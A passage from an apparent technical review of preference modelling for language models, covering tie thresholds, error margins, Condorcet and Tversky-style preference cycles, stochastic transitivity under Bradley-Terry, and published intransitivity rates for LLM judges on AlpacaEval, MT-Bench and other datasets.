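Afsharrad and colleagues take this as evidence that thresholds must be learned together with rewards. But about 22% of pairs in the dataset have a grade of zero and another 33% are slight preferences, according to Wang and colleagues. Calling every pair a tie would therefore be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one level about 55%. All three alternatives do worse than this. Learned thresholds do better, so they capture some information about strength, but the comparison mostly shows that the thresholds fitted afterwards failed on new data.

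Overfitting could explain the failure. The researchers trained these models for five passes through the data, and Wang and colleagues had found that Bradley-Terry models overfit badly after more than one pass over essentially the same data. An overfitted model produces large reward differences on its training pairs, so thresholds fitted to those differences would be wrong for new pairs. Stopping training earlier might have made the alternatives perform much better.

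### Smaller errors or smaller rewards?

The paper's most striking result is that symmetric thresholds greatly reduced the error margin, which is the rejected response's score minus the chosen one's when a model ranks a pair incorrectly. On RewardBench, Llama trained on HelpSteer2 with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss made 433 errors, with a mean margin of 3.83 and a maximum of about 20. With symmetric thresholds, it made 282 errors, with a mean margin of 0.50 and a maximum of about 2.5.

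The mean error margin fell by 87%, a factor of 7.6, and the maximum fell by a factor of about 8. Afsharrad and colleagues interpret the drop in the mean as better calibration, but we would expect similar drops if the rewards had simply become about eight times smaller. The penalty on thresholds limits the size of rewards, and the ordinary model had no comparable limit. Dividing the ordinary model's scores by 8 would lower its mean error margin to 0.48 without changing any rankings.

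Smaller rewards can still be better calibrated. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an error margin of 3.83 means the model gave the correct response a 2% chance of being preferred, compared with 38% for a margin of 0.50. If the ordinary model was overconfident, shrinking its rewards would help, but so would dividing them by a constant chosen on validation data. A fair test would rescale both models' rewards this way and then check, for example, whether responses given a 73% chance of being preferred are preferred 73% of the time. The paper doesn't report such a test.

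The drop from 433 to 282 errors can't come from rescaling. But 282 errors in 2,985 pairs would be an accuracy of 90.6%, well above the 84.3 the paper reports for this method on RewardBench. Although the benchmark's average weights its categories differently, the gap is large enough to suggest that the error analysis used a different checkpoint.

### Agreement and disagreement between studies

In the direct comparisons with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, adding a margin raised average accuracy by 0 to 1.6 points. The scaled loss raised it by 1.0 to 1.2 points in Nvidia's experiments. None of these studies compares its gain with the gain from shuffled grades, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from preference strength.

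The ranking of the methods depends on the benchmark, even for the same trained models. Afsharrad and colleagues found that the scaled loss beat the margin loss in five of six settings on RewardBench but in only two of six on RM-Bench. The RewardBench result agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding.

The ranking of the methods also changes with the base model. On HelpSteer2, soft labels have the lowest RewardBench average of the six methods for Llama and Mistral, and the highest for Zephyr. They average 69.4 with Mistral and 80.7 with Zephyr, although Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B and we would expect similar results. That 11-point gap is larger than the gap between the best and worst loss for Zephyr in any of these RewardBench comparisons, and we would need repeated runs to tell how much of it is chance.

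## Why do judgments go in circles, and what does a single score do with them?

All the losses described so far, including those for ties and grades, give each response a single score, so none of them can reproduce a cycle. This is a flaw when a cycle accurately reflects what people want, but some cycles are mistakes that a model should smooth out.

### Consistent raters with a cyclic majority

Suppose three raters compare the same three responses. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. The cycle comes from pooling the votes, as preference datasets do, and not from any rater's inconsistency or mistake.

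In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) estimate that about 6% of all possible mixes of the six rankings produce a majority cycle. They count every mix as equally likely, so the figure isn't a forecast for real raters.

Consistent raters can produce only fairly weak cycles. Any ranking of A, B and C agrees with at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so the three majorities cannot add up to more than 200%. In the example each majority is 67%, the most that all three can reach at once. Three majorities of 70% would add up to 210%, so if the same people judged every pair, at least a tenth of them must have judged in a circle themselves.

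One person can produce the same pattern over time. Regenwetter (2011) describes an academic adviser who chose the alumni center over the library as a meeting place 20 times out of 30, and the library over the coffee shop 20 times out of 30, and whose choices looked cyclic overall. The adviser may have had a consistent ranking each day that changed from day to day. Regenwetter and two colleagues concluded that people's choices in such experiments are consistent with transitive preferences that vary.

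### One rater with several criteria

A single rater can also consistently hold cyclic preferences. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that we should expect this when people judge by many criteria. Picking whichever response is better on more criteria is a majority vote with criteria in place of voters, so three criteria can be enough to produce Condorcet's paradox.

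Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, gives the example of an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two applicants' IQ scores are within three points, the employer treats them as equally bright and hires the more experienced one. Otherwise the brighter one gets the job. A rater could treat accuracy and clarity the same way, trusting only accuracy differences of more than one point:

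| Response | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

Suppose a judge prefers the more accurate of two responses, but chooses the clearer one when the difference in accuracy is too small to count. A beats B and B beats C on clarity, but C beats A because it is two points more accurate. Tversky calls this rule a lexicographic semiorder.

The rule ignores some information in each comparison, but a rater who uses all of it can also go in circles. In Tversky's more general model, the rater compares two responses one quality at a time, converts each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds these up. Suppose A scores 3, 2 and 1 for accuracy, clarity and warmth, B scores 2, 1 and 3, and C scores 1, 3 and 2. If the advantage equals the difference, all three responses tie, with a total of 6 each. If it is the square root of the difference, a gap of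 2 counts for less than two gaps of 1, so A beats B by 1 + 1 − √2 = 0.59. B beats C and C beats A by the same amount. Squaring the differences instead reverses the cycle, so B beats A, C beats B and A beats C.

Tversky proves that with three or more qualities, this kind of comparison avoids cycles only if the advantage on each quality is proportional to the difference on that quality. In that case, comparing quality by quality gives the same answer as scoring each response separately and comparing the totals. Separate scoring cannot produce cycles, so the *HelpSteer2* preferences, which are calculated from the scores of individual responses, cannot contain one for any single rater. Tversky expected people to compare quality by quality when the display presents the alternatives that way, so the labelling interface may affect how often cycles occur.

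The usual argument that such a rater is making a mistake is the "money pump". Someone who has A, but prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, should pay a little to swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A, and ends up with A again and less money. The same preferences also make the outcome of a knock-out contest depend on the order of the matches, because whichever response sits out the first round wins.

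Tversky nevertheless doubted that intransitive choices are necessarily irrational. Complicated options are hard to compare, and a shortcut that is occasionally intransitive may approximate a person's real preferences better than an attempt to score everything. This defence assumes that the world is not set up to exploit the shortcut. That assumption is less safe in reinforcement learning, because training searches for whatever responses win approval.

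### Mistakes and differences too small to notice

Random error is the most ordinary cause of cycles. A rater who flips a coin for each pair among three items produces a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight outcomes are circular. Even a rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly has a 13% chance of producing a cycle when the items' scores are 2, 1 and 0.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) describes a way to tell such accidents from real cycles. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two directions around the circle are always equally likely:

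P(A over B) · P(B over C) · P(C over A) = P(A over C) · P(C over B) · P(B over A)

In the example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, a cycle has a 6.4% probability in each direction. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A 70% of the time each, independent judgments form a cycle in that direction 34% of the time and in the opposite direction 3% of the time. Cycles are therefore evidence against a single score only if they consistently favor one direction.

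Differences too small to notice cause a milder kind of intransitivity, in which A ties with B and B ties with C, yet A beats C. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, rejected the assumption that indifference must be transitive, because people cannot perceive every difference in utility. Suppose someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five, and tastes 401 cups that range from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. They are indifferent between neighbouring cups because they cannot taste the difference, yet they prefer the first cup to the last.

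This is a limit of perception, and a single score can represent it well. If A, B and C have scores of 1.6, 0.8 and 0 and the tie threshold is 1, A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C. Even without a threshold, labeling each tie as half a win for each side and minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss gives reasonable scores, with B midway between A and C and about 0.76 from each.

Forced choices can create a cycle that isn't in the rater's own preferences. Suppose a rater prefers A to C but considers A and B tied, and B and C tied. If the rater has to pick a winner from each tied pair and does so at random, C beats B and B beats A a quarter of the time. Together with A's win over C, these choices form a cycle.

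### How much consistency does Bradley-Terry require?

A reward model can also be wrong about raters whose majority preferences have no cycles at all. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) defines three levels of consistency for choice probabilities. Suppose A beats B and B beats C at least half the time. Then

- weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least half the time
- moderate stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the smaller of the other two rates
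- strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the larger of them

Each level implies the one before. The weak condition is exactly transitivity of the majority preference, as *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) points out. Bradley-Terry satisfies the strong condition and goes further, because the odds must multiply along the chain. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, only one value will do:

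| How often A beats C | Most demanding condition satisfied |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | None (the majority is cyclic) |
| 50% to just under 60% | Weak |
| 60% to just under 80% | Moderate |
| 80% or more | Strong |
| Exactly 85.7% | Bradley-Terry |

Thurstone's Case V also allows only one value, 86.3%.

*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) discusses a robust class of choice data that meets the moderate condition but not the strong one. The phone plans from earlier show how this can happen. Plans X and Z both save the customer $11.30 compared with Y, but the advantage of X is much easier to see. If Z were a cent cheaper, customers might choose Z over X 51% of the time, X over Y 99% of the time, and Z over Y only 80% of the time. Strong transitivity would require at least 99% for the last comparison. No set of Bradley-Terry scores fits these percentages, even though they contain no cycle.

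Weaker transitivity conditions are an obvious remedy, but they give a model little to learn from. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that under strong transitivity, the error in the estimated win rates shrinks roughly as 1/n for n items, whereas the moderate and weak conditions do not permit meaningful estimation. He and Natenzon find that moderate transitivity predicts new choices significantly better than weak transitivity does. This need not conflict with the first result, which concerns the worst case.

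Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, separate the two kinds of misfit by splitting any set of preferences into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part. Their method is for comparisons with numerical outcomes, but the arithmetic also works for log-odds. Take scores that put A one point above B and B one point above C. Then add a cyclic part of size b, which raises the log-odds of A over B and of B over C by b and lowers those of A over C by b:

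A over B: 1 + b

B over C: 1 + b

A over C: 2 − b

The Bradley-Terry model is exact only at b = 0. Strong transitivity holds until b reaches ½, and the majority becomes cyclic only when b exceeds 2. Between 0 and 2, the preferences contain a cyclic part that any test for majority cycles would miss.

### Different preferences, same scores

When every pair is compared the same number of times and each response has its own free score, the only information from the data that affects the Bradley-Terry loss is each response's total number of wins. The best-fitting scores make each response's predicted total equal its actual total, so any two datasets with the same totals get the same scores.

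Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Every response wins 70% of its comparisons with one rival and 30% with the other, or half overall. As in the earlier cycle of single labels, the best-fitting scores are therefore equal and every prediction is 50%. The table compares this case with three others, including Singh and Davidov's cyclic part at b = 1. Its percentages are for A over B, B over C and A over C, in that order.

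| Preferences | Raters' choices | Bradley-Terry predictions | Bradley-Terry loss | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way tie | 50%, 50%, 50% | 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Cycle | 70%, 70%, 30% | 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.693 | 0.611 |
| No cyclic part | 73%, 73%, 88% | 73%, 73%, 88% | 0.510 | 0.510 |
| Cyclic part, b = 1 | 88%, 88%, 73% | 73%, 73%, 88% | 0.510 | 0.438 |

The model makes the same predictions for the cycle as for the three-way tie, and its training loss is 0.693 in both cases. Only a model that is free to predict each pair separately could reach 0.611 on the cycle, which would distinguish it from the tie. In the last row, the model ranks the responses correctly, so its accuracy would look fine, but it puts the largest score gap between the two closest responses.

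Adding a tie outcome does not help. A Rao-Kupper or Davidson model that has learned from other pairs that ties are common will predict ties most often among these three responses, because their scores are equal, even though raters have definite preferences between them.

Pukdee and colleagues showed that training minimises the average KL divergence between the true choice probabilities and the model's predictions. For the cycle, the lowest divergence any scores can reach is 0.082, the gap between the two losses.

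Frequently compared pairs count for more in this average, so the result depends on how often developers compare each pair. Suppose the raters have the same 70% cycle, but developers compare A and B eight times as often as either of the other pairs. The best-fitting scores then put A 0.68 above B, with C halfway between them. This order matches the raters' preference for A over B but reverses their preferences for B over C and C over A. If developers had compared B and C most often instead, B would have come first and C last.

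These scores also change the language model. In the KL-penalised objective, equal scores leave the odds among the three responses as they were in the reference policy. With β = 0.5, a score difference of 0.68 multiplies the odds of producing A rather than B by about 3.9, even though the raters' preferences are the same as when the scores are equal.

The way developers build a dataset can completely hide a cycle in readers' preferences. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model is exact if the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two sources. Such data cannot contain a systematic cycle, whatever readers would have thought of the responses. A good fit then reflects the two sources and is not evidence that readers' preferences are transitive.

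### When does any suitable score exist?

Liu and colleagues show that replacing Bradley-Terry with a more flexible formula for turning scores into choice probabilities would not let the scores reproduce a cycle. They require only that the reward model score A above B, by any margin, whenever a majority prefers A. For a finite set of at least three responses in which no pair splits exactly 50–50, they prove that such a reward model exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

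No scores can put every winner in a cycle above its loser. If there is no cycle and no tie, the responses have an order in which each one beats all those after it, and any decreasing sequence of numbers can serve as their scores. Liu and colleagues also show that when there are no ties, any longer cycle implies a cycle of three, so checking every triple is enough. When there are ties, this check can miss a cycle. For example, if A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, while A ties with C and B ties with D, no triple is cyclic.

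Tversky had already noted in 1969 that transitivity is necessary for such a scale, and sufficient if the set of alternatives is finite or countable. The set of possible language model responses is countable, because each response is a finite string of tokens. But the theorem only guarantees that the scale puts the alternatives in the right order. A Bradley-Terry model gets the distances wrong for the preferences in the last row of the table, even though they satisfy the theorem's conditions.

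Gathering more responses makes a cycle somewhere almost certain. Liu and colleagues prove that if at least three labelers each rank n responses at random, with all rankings equally likely, then

P(at least one majority cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. A rough calculation shows why. Three labelers can rank three responses in 6³ = 216 ways, of which 12 produce a cycle, or 5.6%. Thirty responses contain ten separate triples, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)^10, or 44%. With 300 responses it is over 99%. Even then, the expected share of cyclic triples is still only 5.6%, so a reward model could agree with most of the majority preferences.

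Random rankings are unrealistic, and Liu and colleagues extend the result to labelers who find some responses better than others. Each response has a positive weight λ. A labeler picks a favourite with probability proportional to its weight, then picks each next response the same way from those that remain. The same kind of bound holds if the weights stay within fixed limits, but the constants depend on the number of labelers.

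In this model, a labeler ranks A above B with probability λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a score of log λ, so a reward model can represent these probabilities exactly for the whole population. If the weights all differ, the chance of a majority cycle falls towards zero as labelers are added and the responses stay fixed. If the rankings are instead completely random, the chance of a cycle among a given three responses rises from 5.6% with three labelers towards 8.8% as more are added.

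The cycles in the extended theorem therefore come from asking a limited number of people about many responses of similar quality. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences, and that developers should model pairwise preferences directly. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) argue for the same change in *REBEL*, but their reasons are that datasets pool different groups of people and that users judge different pairs by different features. These causes can make the population's own preferences cyclic, and collecting more labels would not remove such cycles.

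## How often are judgments cyclic?

Published rates of intransitivity for LLM judges range from 0.25% to more than 80%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the studies count and how they treat ties. Chance alone also produces many cycles, so a rate means little unless we know how many cycles a rater without cyclic preferences would produce.

### How many cycles does chance produce?

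As noted earlier, coin flips make 25% of triads (sets of three responses) cyclic, and even a rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model produces some cycles by chance. These accidental cycles become rarer as the scores move apart. They also become rarer if the rater judges each pair several times and the majority decides, whereas real cycles then become easier to see:

| Rater's preferences | Cyclic triads, one judgment per pair | Cyclic triads, majority of five |
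|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% |
| Scores 0.5 apart | 21% | 13% |
| Scores 1 apart | 13% | 2.6% |
| Scores 2 apart | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time | 37% | 59% |

A cycle rate of 13% from single judgments is therefore not evidence of cyclic preferences if the responses are about one point apart. Repeating the judgments helps only if their errors are independent. An LLM judge at temperature 0, a setting that makes it pick its most likely answer, will mostly repeat its mistakes when it sees the same prompt again.

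For more than three responses, Kendall and Babington Smith worked out in 1940 how to count cyclic triads without checking each one. In a triad without a cycle, exactly one response beats both of the others, and a response with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 triads. If a rater judges every pair of n responses once, without ties, then

cyclic triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ w(w − 1)/2

Seven responses form 35 triads. If the judgments follow a perfect ranking, the responses have 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, and the number of cyclic triads is 35 − 35 = 0. If the bottom response then beats the top one, the wins become 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and the number of cyclic triads rises to 5. Reversing the judgment on the first and third responses instead creates one cyclic triad, and reversing the judgment on two neighbours in the ranking creates none.

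One mistake can thus add from zero to five cycles. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, likewise warn that the number of cycles does not necessarily rise as preferences get further from transitive. Singh and Davidov also show that with four or more items, some cyclic triads are combinations of others. With seven responses, only 15 of the 35 triads are independent, so 35 triads from one prompt are weaker evidence than 35 from separate prompts.

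Kendall and Babington Smith also computed a consistency score by dividing the number of cyclic triads by the largest number possible and subtracting the result from 1. For seven responses, the largest number possible is 14, or 40% of triads. As the number of responses grows, this maximum falls towards 25%, which is the average rate when every judgment is a coin flip. A rate of 25% is therefore moderate when there are few responses but close to the maximum when there are many.

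### People choosing between gambles

The best-known evidence of cycles in human judgments comes from Tversky's 1969 experiments. In one, people chose between five gambles whose chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 as the prize fell from $5 to $4. Neighbouring gambles had nearly equal chances of winning, so a person might prefer the one with the larger prize, yet prefer the last gamble to the first because it had the higher chance of winning.

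Each of the eight participants judged every pair 20 times, and most showed the cycle that Tversky had predicted. But Tversky had selected them from 18 people because they showed signs of intransitivity in a preliminary session. The experiment is therefore evidence that some people make cyclic choices, but it can't be used to estimate how many do.

Regenwetter and two colleagues reanalysed such data in 2011 with a weaker test than Tversky's, which was whether each person's majority choices were transitive. They tested whether a person's choice rates could come from a ranking that varies from one occasion to the next but is always transitive. If so, the rates for A over B, B over C and C over A add up to at most 200%, as in the earlier example of three consistent raters. With up to five options, a person passes the test if their rates stay within this limit for every triad, in both directions.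 Three rates of 65% add up to 195%, so they fail Tversky's test but pass this one, while three rates of 70% add up to 210% and fail both.

Most of the data were compatible with transitive preferences under this test. But with three options, two-thirds of all possible combinations of choice rates pass, so passing is weak evidence that a person's preferences were always transitive.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers a similar explanation for cycles in language models' forced choices. Suppose that for each comparison a model independently picks one of two rankings of three items, A > B > C or B > C > A, with equal probability. B always beats C, while A beats B and C beats A half the time each. The three choices then form a cycle a quarter of the time, as often as coin flips would, even though each choice follows a coherent ranking.

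### Why preference datasets rarely show human cycles

Published rates of cyclic judgments among people comparing language model responses are hard to find. Most preference datasets cannot be used to calculate them, because a cycle requires at least three responses to the same prompt. A Chatbot Arena vote usually compares one pair of responses to a new prompt, and HelpSteer2 has only two responses per prompt.

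A large preference dataset can still be unsuitable for measuring how often judgments are cyclic. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to 300,000 questions, or about four pairs per question. Most come from an earlier dataset, SHP-2, whose preferences are inferred from comment scores on Reddit and Stack Exchange. A later comment counts as preferred to an earlier one if it has a higher score. Each comment has only one score, so the inferred preferences cannot form a cycle, even if readers' direct comparisons would have.

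The human votes on MT-Bench could contain cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes the benchmark as having 80 questions, with two turns per question and six responses per turn. People voted on 1,814 of the 2,400 possible pairs. If the missing pairs are scattered at random, roughly 1,400 triads have votes on all three pairs.

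MT-Bench has fewer than two votes per pair on average. A cycle in these data could come from one inconsistent person, from several consistent people who disagree, or from chance. To separate these causes, the same people would have to judge all three pairs in a triad several times.

Some datasets contain cycles because researchers put them there. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) starts from UltraFeedback, where each response has separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and changes which quality decides the winner from one pair to the next. Response A might beat B on honesty, while B beats C on helpfulness. The four resulting datasets have 216 to 363 examples each. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds cycles in much the same way. Such data can test whether a model can learn a cycle, but they are not evidence of how often cycles occur, because no rater expressed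 these cycles as overall preferences.

### GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges

LLM judges are easier to study because researchers can ask them about every pair. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yi Xu and colleagues used the 805 instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks chatbots by how often a judge prefers their answers to a fixed baseline model's.

For each instruction, a judge compared the answers of three chatbots, two at a time. It saw each pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the four probabilities. They treated an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, then repeated the analysis without ties. The table gives the share of instructions with intransitive judgments:

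| Chatbots | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| One far ahead of two close ones | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| One far behind two close ones | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

The rates with ties include much more than cycles. Three comparisons with three possible outcomes each can turn out in 27 ways, of which 14 are intransitive, but only two of those 14 are true cycles. The other 12 involve ties, as when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. A single score with a tie threshold can produce that pattern. (The paper's printed list of 14 includes two transitive patterns in place of two intransitive ones. This must be a misprint, because counting them would have given far higher rates.)

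Allowing ties also raises the rate of intransitivity expected by chance. A judge that picks a win, a tie or a loss at random is intransitive on 52% of triads, because 14 of the 27 possible combinations of results are intransitive. Without ties, the figure for random choice is 25%. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rates are 21–23% with ties and 2% or less without them, so both are well below chance.

True cycles were rare for both judges. GPT-4-Turbo's highest rate, 2.86%, is almost exactly what chance would produce for a rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model with scores 2 apart. We don't know how far apart the judge's scores for these answers were, but the rate alone is not evidence that its preferences were cyclic.

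A low rate of cycles doesn't make GPT-3.5-Turbo a good judge, because a judge that always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle. Xu and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, determined GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices once they averaged over both orders.

### Position bias and prompts

GPT-4-Turbo's judgments were most often intransitive when all three chatbots performed similarly. The same pattern appeared across all triads from a pool of 20 chatbots. The order of presentation also matters most when answers are close in quality.

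When judging the three close chatbots, GPT-4-Turbo preferred the same answer in both orders for all three pairs on 217 instructions. Its judgments were intransitive on only one of those 217, compared with 67 of the other 588. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is a major cause of intransitivity but not the only one, though for these chatbots the evidence for another cause depends on that one instruction.

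This comparison alone cannot show that order effects cause cycles, because close answers could produce both. In a more direct test, showing GPT-4-Turbo each pair in both orders, instead of one random order, reduced intransitivity by 17–44%. The same change slightly increased intransitivity for GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose choices changed with the order on over 96% of instructions. Averaging two opposite choices gives a probability near 50%, which counts as a tie in the analysis.

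The wording of the prompt mattered even more. These are GPT-4-Turbo's results for the three close chatbots:

| Prompt | Intransitive, with ties | Intransitive, without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Choose directly | 8.4% | 2.9% |
| Choose directly, using a checklist | 8.0% | 2.9% |
| Reason first | 19.0% | 5.8% |
| Reason first, with a tie option | 17.9% | 11.4% |
| Reason first, with a checklist and a tie option | 24.0% | 17.3% |

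The rate with ties varies by a factor of three across the rows, although the judge and the answers are the same in each. Reasoning before judging made GPT-4-Turbo less sensitive to the order of the answers but more intransitive. This may be because the judge makes firmer choices after reasoning. Opposite firm choices in the two orders average to a tie, whereas two hesitant choices can still leave a slight preference.

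### Cycles between whole chatbots

Averaging over instructions removes most of the cycles found on single instructions. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, none of the 1,140 triads among the 20 chatbots was cyclic. When they made only one call per comparison, in a random order, they found a cycle in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B.

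The averages still did not fit a single scale perfectly. When their answers were compared, GPT-4-Turbo beat GPT-4o half the time, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that GPT-4-Turbo will also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but the actual rate was 72%.

Small discrepancies like this matter on a leaderboard that compares every chatbot with one baseline. When the researchers used each of the 20 chatbots as the baseline in turn, only 20% kept the same rank throughout. They propose a round robin instead, which compares every chatbot with every other and combines the results using the Bradley-Terry model. With a correction for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%.

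A round robin prevents the choice of one opponent from deciding the ranking, though it doesn't remove cycles. Some of the gain may also come from more data, since 20 chatbots form 190 pairs and a fixed baseline uses only 19. Matching each new chatbot with opponents of similar strength takes about 65 pairings and does nearly as well as the full round robin.

### Why ELSPR reports 68%

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher non-transitivity of 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max, a large model from Alibaba, also on AlpacaEval questions. The judge reasoned before choosing, and compared seven chatbots' answers to each question in both orders. If its choice changed with the order, the researchers recorded a tie.

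They then looked for groups of at least three responses in which a chain of wins and ties leads from every response to every other. They left out groups in which every comparison was a tie. The 67.96% is the share of responses that belong to such a group, not the share of triads.

Suppose that a judge ranks seven responses perfectly, except that its choice between neighbours in the ranking depends on the order. The same judgments then give three different rates:

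| What the study counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| True cycles among triads | 0 of 35 (0%) |
| Triads with any intransitive pattern, including ties | 5 of 35 (14%) |
| Responses caught in a group, as in *ELSPR* | 7 of 7 (100%) |

The third rate is 100% because the ties form a chain from the worst response to the best, while the best clearly beats the worst. A single score with a tie threshold would reproduce all of these judgments. The random baseline is also far higher than for triads. Over 99% of responses would belong to such a group if the judge flipped a coin for every choice in each order.

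The 68% is therefore compatible with the low rates for GPT-4-Turbo. The rate also doesn't simply rise or fall with the judge's strength. The small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a rate of 81.5%, but Auto-J, an older judge with 13 billion parameters, had a rate of 56.6%, lower than Qwen2.5-Max's.

Yu and colleagues used these groups to filter training data for a new judge. Within each group, they ranked responses by number of wins and discarded every choice that contradicted the ranking. This removed about 20% of Qwen2.5-Max's choices. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Qwen2.5-Max's choices, with and without the filter.

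Averaged over five training sets and five test sets, the filter lowered the share of responses in such groups from 64.28% to 50.50%. Deleting a random 20% of the data had almost no effect. When each judge was tested on the same type of question it was trained on, the average share was 59.9% with all the data, 60.1% after random deletion and 46.7% after filtering.

The filtered judges agreed with human raters only slightly more often, 67.1% of the time compared with 66.5% before, and with about 650 test questions, a gain that small could be due to chance. The filter also discards at least one of the two choices whenever the judge's preference depends on the order, so the new judges may mainly have learned to be less sensitive to order. That lowers this measure even if the number of true cycles stays the same.

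### Other judges and datasets

Wang, Zhang and Choi provide the clearest evidence of how much the treatment of response order matters. They used GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B to compare MT-Bench responses in both orders and combined the judgments in two ways. One method records a tie if the judge's choice changes with the order. The other averages the judge's probabilities across both orders before determining the result, so a strong preference in one order can outweigh a weak one in the other.

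When Llama-3.1-8B reasoned before judging, 23.4% of triads were intransitive with the first method and 4.0% with the second. For GPT-4o, the rates were 2.6% and 0.7%. Most of the smaller model's apparent intransitivity therefore came from discarding information about how strongly it preferred each response.

Reasoning made GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B more intransitive, as it did GPT-4-Turbo. But with averaged probabilities, it also raised their accuracy on MT-Bench, from 85.9% to 87.3% for GPT-4o and from 76.5% to 80.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, so a more transitive judge isn't necessarily more accurate.

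The same researchers had GPT-4o compare responses from Nectar, a dataset with seven responses per prompt. GPT-4o rated each pair on a five-point scale without reasoning first, and the researchers averaged its ratings over both orders of the pair. On a sample of 1,000 prompts, 2.0% of triads were intransitive.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found intransitivity in 10.8% of UltraFeedback samples with Llama-3-8B as the judge and 7.6% with Llama-3-70B. When the judges considered only how well responses followed instructions, the rates fell to 8.5% and 6.0%. This may be because a narrower criterion leaves the judge less room to weigh different qualities in different pairs, but the paper doesn't test this explanation.

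UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, so the baseline depends on whether a sample is a triad or a whole prompt. Coin flips produce a cycle in 25% of triads and at least one cycle in 62.5% of prompts. Tripathi and colleagues name HelpSteer2 as a second dataset but report no rate for it, as we would expect, since it has only two responses per prompt and a cycle needs at least three.

Stronger judges were not always more transitive. Llama-3-70B had a lower rate of cycles than Llama-3-8B, and GPT-4o had a lower rate than Llama-3.1-8B, but without ties, GPT-4-Turbo produced more cycles than GPT-3.5-Turbo for two of the four sets of chatbots Xu and colleagues tested. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger models have replaced them, so the rates are a poor guide to the judges developers use in late 2026.

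The table compares the main rates from 2025. In the MT-Bench rows, the lower figure is the rate without reasoning and the higher figure is the rate with it.

| Study | Judge | Unit counted | Treatment of ties | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Triads, AlpacaEval | Near-even averages are ties | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Triads, AlpacaEval | No ties | 0.25–2.9% |
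| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Triads, AlpacaEval | Near-even averages are ties | 20.9–22.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Triads, AlpacaEval | No ties | 0.25–2.0% |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Max | Responses caught in any cycle, including chains of ties | Order-dependent choices are ties | 68.0% |
| Wang, Zhang and Choi | GPT-4o | Triads, MT-Bench | Order-dependent choices are ties | 2.2–2.6% |
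| Wang, Zhang and Choi | GPT-4o | Triads, MT-Bench | Probabilities averaged over orders, so ties are rare | 0.3–0.7% |
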